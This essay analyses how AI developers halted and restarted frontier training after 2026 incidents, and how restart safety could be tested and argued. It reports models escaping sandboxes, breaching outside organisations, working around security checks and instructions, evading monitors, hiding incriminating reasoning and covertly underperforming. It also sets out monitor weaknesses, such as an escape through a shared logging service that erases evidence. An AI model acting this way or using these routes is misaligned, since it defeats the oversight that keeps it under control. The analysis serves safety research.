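This approach keeps one unready environment from delaying the rest, but it depends on how strictly reviewers apply the test. Anthropic found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic later acknowledged that the spring security effort had also failed to cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where the summer incidents occurred.

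A restart can also leave part of a halt in force. When OpenAI resumed frontier training in October after a second halt, it kept the models off the internet pending better safeguards that would "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would be. The halt on internet access therefore had no usable exit condition.

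### OpenAI's halt by date

OpenAI's summer halt was several overlapping halts, with different scopes and different endings. The table combines the company's posts with its technical report.

| Date (2026) | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July and soon after | ExploitGym; use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited path for code execution "fairly quickly", then individual workloads |
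| 23 to 29 July | The research models behind most of the attack, and models derived from them | Individual workloads, under restrictions and after review |
| 7 August | Astra activities that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra activities that met them |
| Announced 18 August | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run; many workloads awaiting migration | Smaller-scale training and tests, some Astra work |
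| 28 August | Nothing new | The large RL run |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs, still on hold | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

The first restart came early, when OpenAI began readmitting workloads one by one. It did not publish the test each workload had to pass, how many passed, or who made each decision.

The two-week pause has no published start or end date. OpenAI referred to it in the past tense on 18 August and said in September that it came after the Hugging Face incident. But ETV Bharat, reporting on the August announcement, wrote that engineers "will work" on security during the pause, as if it were still under way. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in mid-August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. The end of one pause did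 not mean a return to normal, so any figure for the length of "the halt" has to specify which halt it covers.

The halt also had two triggers, the incident and Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The halt therefore needed two exit conditions. In its announcements, OpenAI put both under one programme of improvements and did not state which improvements had to be complete before a given activity could resume.

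The order of the restarts is also unusual. By 1 September OpenAI had resumed the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones, so it was not restarting runs from smallest to largest. Most likely, OpenAI readmitted work as each environment met the new requirements and gave its most important run high priority. There may be good reasons for this order, since an experimental run can carry unusual risks, but OpenAI did not give any.

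### The reason for restarting the large run

On 18 August, OpenAI said that before its largest planned run it would use smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how its models behaved, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". These conditions depend on results, since the smaller runs could have produced bad behaviour, the safeguards could have failed and the evidence of alignment could have been weak.

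On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting "the new safety and security requirements" in place. That reason does not cover how well the requirements worked, and OpenAI did not mention what it had learned from the smaller runs.

The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the September post cannot tell whether OpenAI met the August conditions, replaced them or decided that meeting part of them was enough. The new requirements may have included a minimum result for alignment tests, since OpenAI had used the two-week pause to strengthen its "alignment training and thresholds". The smaller runs may also have gone well. OpenAI restarted only ten days after the first statement, although the smaller runs had already begun when it made that statement.

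OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. It described the new isolation and monitoring in its August post. In its technical report, dated two days before the restart, it claimed that if the current monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This supports the choice of monitor, but only against an attack that OpenAI had already studied.

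The same report describes several other controls as unfinished. OpenAI was still restricting outbound connections, adding sensors to detect intrusions and developing a tool to stop evaluations across the whole company. It also planned to clarify who had the right to make important decisions after a misalignment incident, including "approving restoration". The large run may not have needed all of these measures, but OpenAI did not publish which ones it did need, so outsiders cannot compare the unfinished work with the restart condition.

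The September post also contains test results, but they are for Astra, which was close to release. The large run was for future versions of Astra. Good behaviour in one model is some evidence about its successors, especially if OpenAI trains them with the same methods. It is weaker evidence about a run meant to make the model more capable, and it does not show whether the training environment could contain what the run might produce.

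The post omits the results of the smaller runs meant to inform the large run, their size relative to it, the level of alignment OpenAI required, and the name or role of whoever approved the restart. It also leaves unclear what "restarted" means. In August OpenAI called the large run *planned*, which suggests that it had not begun, but in September OpenAI said it had previously paused the run. An interrupted run needs different checks from a new one, because the partly trained model may already have learned something unwanted.

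OpenAI could have published most of this without helping an attacker. It could have issued a one-page notice that identified the starting checkpoint, summarised the smaller runs, marked each requirement as pass or fail, and named who approved the restart. It could have kept details of particular security weaknesses private.

Later findings show why the difference between requirements and results matters. After July, OpenAI cut many of its research systems' connections to the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI assigned agents to attack these services, and that in almost every one the agents found flaws that gave them limited forms of internet access. This does not prove that the August restart was reckless. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes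 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as having found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But similar testing before 28 August might have found some of the same flaws, which would have counted against a claim that the safeguards were ready.

### Does the sequence fit the Critical clause?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied with this clause depends on which of two plausible dates it took effect on.

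If the clause took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it stopped nothing. OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the large run for Astra's successors had resumed four days earlier. A company could always avoid the halt by delaying the designation until its safeguards were ready.

The more natural date is 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level and began to act on it. Axios described the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the framework. Forlini reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's post that day said only that it "may" be.

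On 7 August, however, OpenAI paused only the activities in Astra's development that did not yet meet its stricter controls, according to its post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The post lists those controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On the literal reading of the clause, specifying the controls was enough to end a halt, so any general halt ended as soon as it began.

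Without a published Critical standard, outsiders cannot check whether the controls would meet it. The record contains even less about the framework's other requirement, sufficient safeguards *during development*. On 1 September, OpenAI explicitly judged Astra's safeguards sufficient *for release*. Several of them, such as refusing harmful requests and applying stricter limits to high-risk accounts, are meant to stop customers misusing the model and do little to contain a model in training.

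The sequence therefore fits the literal clause, but OpenAI has not published enough to show that it met the stricter requirement. Part of the difficulty is that the clause assumes a model reaches Critical on a known day and that all its development then stops. OpenAI instead spent more than three weeks unsure of the model's level and held back only some of the work. A better clause would take effect as soon as the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. It would require a separate written judgement that the safeguards are sufficient for training, and would apply that judgement to each planned run, including runs that train a successor.

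### Anthropic's narrower halt

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The tests took place in environments built by an outside partner. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

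Anthropic later paused some training as well. By 31 August, when it announced all the pauses, most of the work had resumed, so Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the training pause and its partial end together.

| Activity | Position on 31 August | Stated grounds or remaining condition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Resumed after a brief pause | Live blocking of escape attempts, a search of recent transcripts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
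| External cyber evaluations of pre-release models | Resumed | New practices for testing partners |
| RL training | Mostly resumed, after a pause of several weeks in higher-risk environments | A similar live monitor, adapted so that training does not encourage models to evade it |
| Some high-risk RL environments | Paused | Manual review |
| Other high-risk RL environments | Paused | An updated version of the monitor |

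Anthropic gave clearer reasons than OpenAI gave for its large run, because Anthropic gave a separate reason for each part of its halt. The last two rows are the most useful for someone drafting a restart rule. From them, the staff responsible for an environment can see what must happen before it restarts, and the rest of the training can continue in the meantime. But they don't specify what the manual review must find or how well the updated monitor must perform.

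The conditions for outside testing also address the faults Anthropic found. The prompts had not specified which systems were off limits to Claude, so partners must now state the targets and boundaries. Nobody had noticed the open connection, so partners must check the configuration before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task may look for a way around it. A live monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise must end any run that crosses them.

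Anthropic resumed the internal tests before it had fixed every problem it found. It searched recent transcripts and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. None had led to harm outside the sandbox, and Anthropic was still correcting them at the end of August. That may be a reasonable risk with live blocking in place. Anthropic's condition for restarting was therefore that the barriers worked, even if some known faults remained.

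Anthropic also did not wait to understand why the models had behaved as they did. At the end of August it was still investigating whether they had known their targets were real. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but in a later assessment it withdrew that emphasis and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

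The decision to restart isolated tests still seems fairly well justified after this change of view. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline, and it found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour involved. The decision to resume RL training is harder to judge, because training can strengthen the tendencies that the later assessment identified. Anthropic found no sign that biased reasoning had increased during the runs it examined, but it published that finding after most of the training had resumed.

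Isolation also can't be used for tests that need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic treats such tests of unreleased models as a separate category. It will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can "reliably detect and halt" a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic has not published a detection rate that would count as reliable, so this part of the restart still depends on case-by-case judgement.

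## Testing whether the new safeguards work

A developer can use "reliable" detection as a condition for ending a halt once it has decided which failures a safeguard must catch, how often, and in what circumstances. It can start with the failure that caused the halt. The developer finds the cause, changes the safeguards, tests them against a repeat of the original failure and against related failures that it did not use in the repair, and then monitors the system in limited operation.

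The procedure is best suited to incident halts. After a threshold halt, there may be no past failure to repeat, so the developer has to test against failures it can foresee, or use one from another model's incident, as OpenAI did for Astra.

### From the cause to limited operation

An explanation of an incident should cover why the model tried to do something it shouldn't and why the safeguards let it. Logs usually show which barrier failed, but they are less helpful on why the model tried, because its written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The developer can check an explanation by using it to make a prediction. For example, if a badly configured service let the model out, testers should be able to get out through other services with the same configuration. If they can't, the explanation is probably incomplete.

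Developers usually change several safeguards at once. That is fine for the restart itself, since all of them will be running. But testing them only together can't show which ones were effective, so the results don't justify loosening any one of them later.

The developer can test the safeguards against the original failure by running the new monitor on a recording of the incident, or by putting the model back in a reconstruction of the environment and letting it act again. A recording is the same every time and contains real misconduct, so it is a good test of whether the monitor detects that misconduct. But it can't show how the model would respond to the new safeguards or whether retraining worked. A rerun tests the model, the barriers and the monitor together, though the model may behave differently this time.

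Reruns under the new safeguards therefore need to be compared with reruns under the old ones. If, to use invented numbers, the failure appears in 40 of 100 reruns under the old safeguards and in none of 100 under the new ones, the repair has probably worked, at least for this failure. If the failure appears in neither set, the reconstruction has left out whatever caused it, and the clean result is not evidence that the new safeguards work.

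OpenAI's claim that its new monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time is based on a recording. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The recording can't show whether the staff on duty would have believed the alert and stopped the run.

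Testing for related failures shows whether the repair works beyond the original case. A test might give the model a different route to the same goal, the same route in a different task, or a task it cannot complete. People who did not work on the repair should write these tests, and the developer should keep the tests out of training and hidden from the engineers until the repair is finished. Passing them is much better evidence than passing the original test again, but they cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.

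Limited operation can reveal problems that the other steps miss, because the model encounters real tasks, real users and real faults in the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company required a new set of alignment tests before internal use, then a period of restricted use before more staff could have Astra as a coding agent. Limited operation needs good monitoring more than the other steps do, because a month without reported problems may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed.

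### The long-horizon model

OpenAI went through most of this procedure with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In about May 2026, the company had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when some of its staff began using the model under monitoring.

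In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. It stated in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning that it was avoiding the check.

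OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had caught neither behaviour, and the company paused access. It identified two main causes. Its safeguards checked actions one at a time, but the harm came from a sequence of steps that each looked acceptable. Its models also became worse at retaining instructions as a task went on. OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the task. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and let users see more clearly what the model was doing.

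OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning the model in "a small set" of the internal environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is a sensible basis for a small, reversible step. OpenAI also reported that doing better on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. Few developers publish findings on this link, which gives a test much of its value.

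The evidence would not support a much larger step. OpenAI did not publish how many actions the safeguards caught and missed, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20 to 60 percent or from 80 to 99 percent. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the reruns did not always reproduce the original misconduct, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The post also does not mention any failures that OpenAI set aside for testing instead of using them to design the repair.

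In one of the misses rated low-severity, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, the model looked through other machines under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees. The low ratings may be right, since the damage would have been limited. But a developer should rate an attempt by what it would have done if it had worked, and should write the rating rule before seeing the misses, because otherwise the condition that all misses be minor is too easy to meet.

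The weeks without a serious circumvention are informative only to the extent that monitoring would have detected one. The Hugging Face attack happened during those weeks, and OpenAI did not stop the evaluation behind it until about 20 July. After the restart, the company also kept tuning the new safeguards, aiming to reduce needless interruptions without weakening them. Each adjustment produces a monitor slightly different from the one the company tested, so it should rerun the replay set after every change.

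### How much a clean result rules out

The counts matter because small tests leave a lot of room for bad luck and good luck. The numbers in this part are invented.

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials of a new safeguard and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials without a failure give a bound of about 10 percent.

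Whether a 1 percent failure rate is low enough depends on what the developer restarts. That rate allows for about one failure in a trial period of 100 tasks and 10,000 in a training run of a million tasks.

The same approximation also applies to limited operation. Six weeks without a serious incident are compatible with an underlying rate of one every two weeks. If the developer then gave ten times as many people access and the rate per user stayed the same, there would be about five incidents a week.

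Suppose a monitor catches 19 of 20 replayed failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 75 percent to 99.9 percent. Over a thousand real escape attempts, a monitor at the bottom of that range would miss about 250, while a monitor at the top would miss only about one. To tell them apart, a developer needs to replay hundreds of different failures, but after an incident it may have only a handful.

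Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the safeguard will face. Neither assumption is likely to hold fully.

Trials are dependent when they share something that affects the result, such as an environment, a task or a starting prompt. Thirty runs in one environment therefore provide less evidence than thirty independent runs. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each environment and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. The table applies this correction to 300 clean trials.

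| Make-up of the 300 trials | Roughly equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated tasks | 300 | 1% |
| 10 environments with 30 runs each, *ρ* = 0.2 | 44 | 7% |
| 10 environments with 30 runs each, *ρ* = 1 | 10 | 26% |

The replay score has the same problem. If the 20 failures came from four incidents, and replays of the same incident nearly always have the same result, the developer has tested the monitor about four times. Even a monitor that catches all four could have a true catch rate of only 40 percent.

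Tuning safeguards to a test biases the results in a way that no formula can correct. A developer that adjusts its monitor to catch 20 known failures learns only that the monitor can detect those failures. It might catch 19 of them but only half of all new ones. Results on a set of 300 tasks are biased in the same way if engineers have used those tasks to find and remove faults. Each further attempt at the same test also raises the chance of passing by luck. The developer therefore has to test on the unused, related failures, and replace them once it has used them to make repairs.

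Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If it recognises all 300, the trials provide no upper bound. The measured catch rate can also be too high, since a model that saves its more careful misconduct for real situations is easier for the monitor to catch in the reruns. Recordings of real incidents avoid this problem, as long as the model did not think the incident was a test.

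### The published Astra tests

On 1 September 2026, after its August halt, OpenAI published two comparisons between Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In a separate test with decoy targets, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of trials and Astra never did.

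The jailbreak result matters more for release than for restarting a training run. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. Some of that gap probably comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI explains that attacker models were told to write prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests that would beat past GPT models, so it expected the older models to score lower. Any prompt that had already beaten Sol would lower Sol's score, whereas none had been tried on Astra before.

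OpenAI took reasonable steps against tuning. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used to generate training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach after reading each answer. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra did better against them than earlier models did, too. This is a good example of testing for related failures that played no part in the repair.

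The conversational test's scoring is also worth copying. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's *n* attempts. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 59 percent of the time. A refusal rate per request can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is against a persistent attacker. The 59 percent figure is not an estimate of Astra's security, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI adds classifiers in production that make attacks harder.

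The decoy test is closer to a restart test, because it recreates the situation behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI placed decoys in the security infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. A model could work on its assigned task or go after the decoys to cheat. The test ran in a simulated environment with safeguards set to observe but not intervene, so the result reflects the models' own behaviour.

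Sol's result makes Astra's much more informative because it shows that the decoys were tempting and within reach. If Astra had shared Sol's rate of 56 percent, the chance of seeing no attempts in even ten independent trials would be less than one in 3,000. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it did not score zero by doing nothing. These results are strong evidence that Astra behaves differently from Sol in this test. How well they show that Astra's true rate is close to zero depends on the number and variety of trials, and on how closely the test resembles real work.

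In a related test, OpenAI started each trial just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry something similar, or use a poor configuration to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass it. This result widens the evidence a little, because the tasks were ordinary office work rather than cyberattacks.

OpenAI revised its account of these results on 9 September to clarify how the decoy test relates to Astra's training, identify which alignment tests it had built after training, and add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That caution is correct, because a test built from an incident is a poor guide to how a model behaves in other situations if similar examples also shaped its training.

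The system card also reports a smaller improvement in a broader test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Because the simulation used ordinary tasks, it may be a better guide to everyday internal use than a decoy built around one incident.

Even the halving could partly reflect misconduct becoming harder to see, if the flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, and could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Because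 OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, these tests show what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. A restart that relies on monitoring still has to account for that ability.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it would probably fail to catch covert underperformance, according to the AI news publication Transformer. Transformer also reports that Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was covertly underperforming on some safety-related tasks. His worry is not a finding, but if he is right, a developer could get a clean result from a model that had not really been tested.

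OpenAI later proposed a partial remedy in its late-September guidelines for RL training, which recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For a restart rule, the developer could report each result twice, once for all trials and once for trials where the model shows no sign of recognising the test. This is a minimum correction because it excludes only the trials where recognition shows up in the model's reasoning.

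### The halt after 20 September

The September halt offers better evidence about containment tests, but some reports date the incident wrongly. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. IT之家, drawing on OpenAI's November policy post, gives 20 September, as does the Greek news site InfoCom. The later date is correct, because The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV probably left the zero off "20".

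On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. The incident was an unplanned test of the safeguards from August. The isolation failed, but according to Business Today, the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI's target for an alert was 30 minutes.

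One catch in one known escape is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 2.5 percent. The count is also biased, because it leaves out any escape that no monitor or person noticed. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

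A developer can also test how quickly it can stop a model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI later described a control that stops further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own. With the September response times, the model would stop less than 19 minutes after the breach, plus however long the person took to decide. Unannounced drills would show whether the whole process is that fast in the middle of the night. The developer would then have to judge how much harm a model could do before it is stopped.

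During the halt, OpenAI fixed the configuration error and also used its strongest models to attack its own research environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The agents that found flaws in its connected services were part of this wider campaign. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the campaign found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

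The campaign was a serious attempt to test related failures. If OpenAI had only repeated the September escape, it would have confirmed one repair and left the others undone. The campaign also tested the right thing, since models in training may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so the enclosure has to hold however they behave.

It is less clear what the campaign shows about the repaired environment, because fixing the weaknesses it found proves little about how many others remain. To test for those, the developer needs a second campaign against the repaired environment, preferably with different attackers. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune reports one before the restart. OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that was both easy and hidden, but there could still be difficult routes that stay hidden and easy ones that the monitors would see.

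Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. Its 10 finds suggest about 20 weaknesses in total. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about 4. If the teams search in similar ways, they will find the same easy weaknesses and the estimate will be too low. Agents based on the same model are likely to search in similar ways, so one of the teams should use a different model or human experts.

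Attacks by AI agents have two further limits. First, the next training run may produce a model more capable than the attackers, so an enclosure that held against today's model may not hold against its successor. Second, if the agents covertly underperform, the enclosure will look stronger than it is. OpenAI's September guidelines address the first limit by recommending repeated attacks with checkpoints from frontier training runs, and attacks on every service that a model could access during training.

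The most important step at the restart may have been to change the work itself, by keeping OpenAI's models offline and giving them a large stored collection of web pages to use instead. OpenAI then needed evidence from tests only that the models could not get online, rather than evidence that they behaved well there. According to Engadget, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

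Offline training still depends on software barriers. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. According to the same report, OpenAI's essential condition is being able to prevent unauthorised access to the open internet at any time. No finite set of tests can establish that, but a developer can show that named attackers, with a stated amount of time and computing power, failed to get out of a particular version of the environment.

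The version tested matters because the environments keep changing. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously on X in September, described thousands of researchers building, modifying and testing them, with access to many tools and resources. A test result from 1 October may not apply to an environment that someone reconfigured on 2 October. A restart condition should therefore state which version passed and which changes require a new test, such as a more capable model, a new outside connection or a change to the monitor.

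## Making the case that a restart is safe

Even if every test goes well, a developer has to infer from the results whether a future training run will be safe, although the model will change during that run. In a safety case, the developer writes out this reasoning in full so that others can look for weak steps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore energy, healthcare and car industries adopted them later.

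### What a case adds to passed tests

Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Work stays halted until the developer has shown why the run is safe enough, and an open question counts against restarting. If the developer only had to pass its tests, anyone who opposed the restart would have to find something wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

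A case also has to cover dangers other than the one that caused the halt, because a developer could otherwise repair that fault and restart with a larger danger unaddressed. When OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model, its replay tests checked for misconduct that its staff had already seen. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. A full case would have had to address what else a persistent model could do inside the company, such as damaging shared code, and whether thieves could steal its weights.

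### The parts of a case

The statement that agents in a training environment cannot reach the internet is a *claim*, which is either true or false. The *evidence* is the data that bears on it, perhaps a log of 500 failed attempts to get out. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the attackers were as skilled as the model will be and tried every kind of connection the environment has. An *assumption* is something the argument depends on but the case does not prove, for instance that nobody will reconfigure the network between the test and the run.

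A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the argument. If a tester finds an open connection, the claim is false. If the attackers weren't really trying, the claim may still be true, but their 500 failures are no longer much reason to believe it.

A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for going directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reviewer who doubts such a claim can't tell which step of the reasoning to challenge.

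Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. They also sketch one for a frontier AI system, with the top claim that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The sketch covers two hazards: the system could help someone build or use weapons of mass destruction, or it could only appear to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

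### A worked case for a large RL run

Suppose a developer halted after a model escaped from its sandbox and now wants to restart a large RL run. The numbers here are invented. The top claim might read: "Training model X from checkpoint 12, for up to a million tasks, in version 7 of the offline environment, is acceptably safe." The checkpoint, the number of tasks and the version of the environment make up the setting. If the developer changes any of them, it has to check whether the argument still holds.

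The developer will accept at most a 3 in 1,000 chance that the run causes severe harm. It has identified three ways this could happen: the model breaks into another organisation's systems, someone steals the weights, or the model sabotages the developer's own research. It allows each hazard a risk of 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total stays within the limit even if the hazards are related. But the total leaves out any unlisted hazards, so the case also needs an argument that the list is reasonably complete.

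The branch for the first hazard can follow how OpenAI divides its safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses alignment to make harmful actions less likely, security measures to limit what a model can reach, and monitoring to detect and respond to what it does. The developer can turn each into a claim with a number.

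| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The chance of a serious escape attempt during the run is at most 20% | Smaller training runs, alignment tests, audits of the training tasks | The large run will produce tendencies like those in the smaller runs |
| Containment | If the model tries, the chance that it gets out is at most 5% | Attacks by AI agents and by human experts on the repaired environment | The attackers are at least as capable as any model the run will produce |
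| Monitoring | If it gets out, the chance that staff fail to stop it in time is at most 10% | Replays of varied incidents, unannounced drills | An escape leaves the monitors working |

The risk from this hazard is the chance that the model tries to escape, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the chance that nobody stops the model after it escapes. That is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which equals the allowance.

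About 30 unrelated escapes, all caught in time, would support the monitoring figure. The other two figures would depend more on judgement, because the weaknesses that attackers find aren't a random sample and small runs may be a poor guide to large ones. Uncertainty also adds up, so a developer that is 95 percent confident in each figure can guarantee only 85 percent confidence that all three hold.

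The alignment claim is deliberately modest. In its policy post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied more on containment and monitoring at that stage. A case for release would need a much stronger alignment claim, because customers use the model outside containment.

In practice, the alignment branch would split into narrower claims. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, will assess at OpenAI: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A clean record in internal use is weak evidence if staff couldn't have detected an attempt, so a case should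 show that they could before it relies on the record.

The containment branch also needs to cover agents acting together. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers first assess each subsystem alone, such as one AI agent and the classifier that monitors it, and then look for harm from interactions between subsystems. Even if each of a million isolated tasks is safe on its own, together they can be dangerous if agents can share what they have learned, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. The developer therefore needs a further claim that agents working on separate tasks can't communicate. OpenAI already has its strongest models test this.

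### When two safeguards fail together

Multiplying the three figures is valid only if each one describes what happens after the earlier safeguards have failed. The monitoring figure therefore has to show how often monitoring fails when a model has escaped, but the developer measured it mostly on replays with the monitoring system intact.

Suppose a reviewer finds that the monitors read their records from an internal logging service, and that agents can also escape through this service. By taking over that one service, an agent can both escape and erase the evidence. OpenAI's experience suggests this is realistic, since its attacking agents found flaws in the logging services connected to its research systems.

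If half of all likely escapes go through the logging service, and the monitors miss every one of those, the chance that nobody stops an escaped model rises from 10 percent to 55 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1). The risk from this hazard is then 5.5 in 1,000, more than the developer was willing to accept from all three hazards combined.

The monitoring claim no longer holds, so the top claim doesn't either. The alignment claim still holds because the flaw doesn't affect whether the model will try to escape. The containment claim also holds, provided the attackers had already treated the logging service as a possible escape route. The replay results are still accurate, but they apply only to escapes that don't tamper with the records.

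If the developer kept the shared service, it would have to show that the chance of an escape attempt was below about 3.6 percent instead of 20 percent. It would be much easier to send the records to a separate system that agents can't reach, and then repeat the drills.

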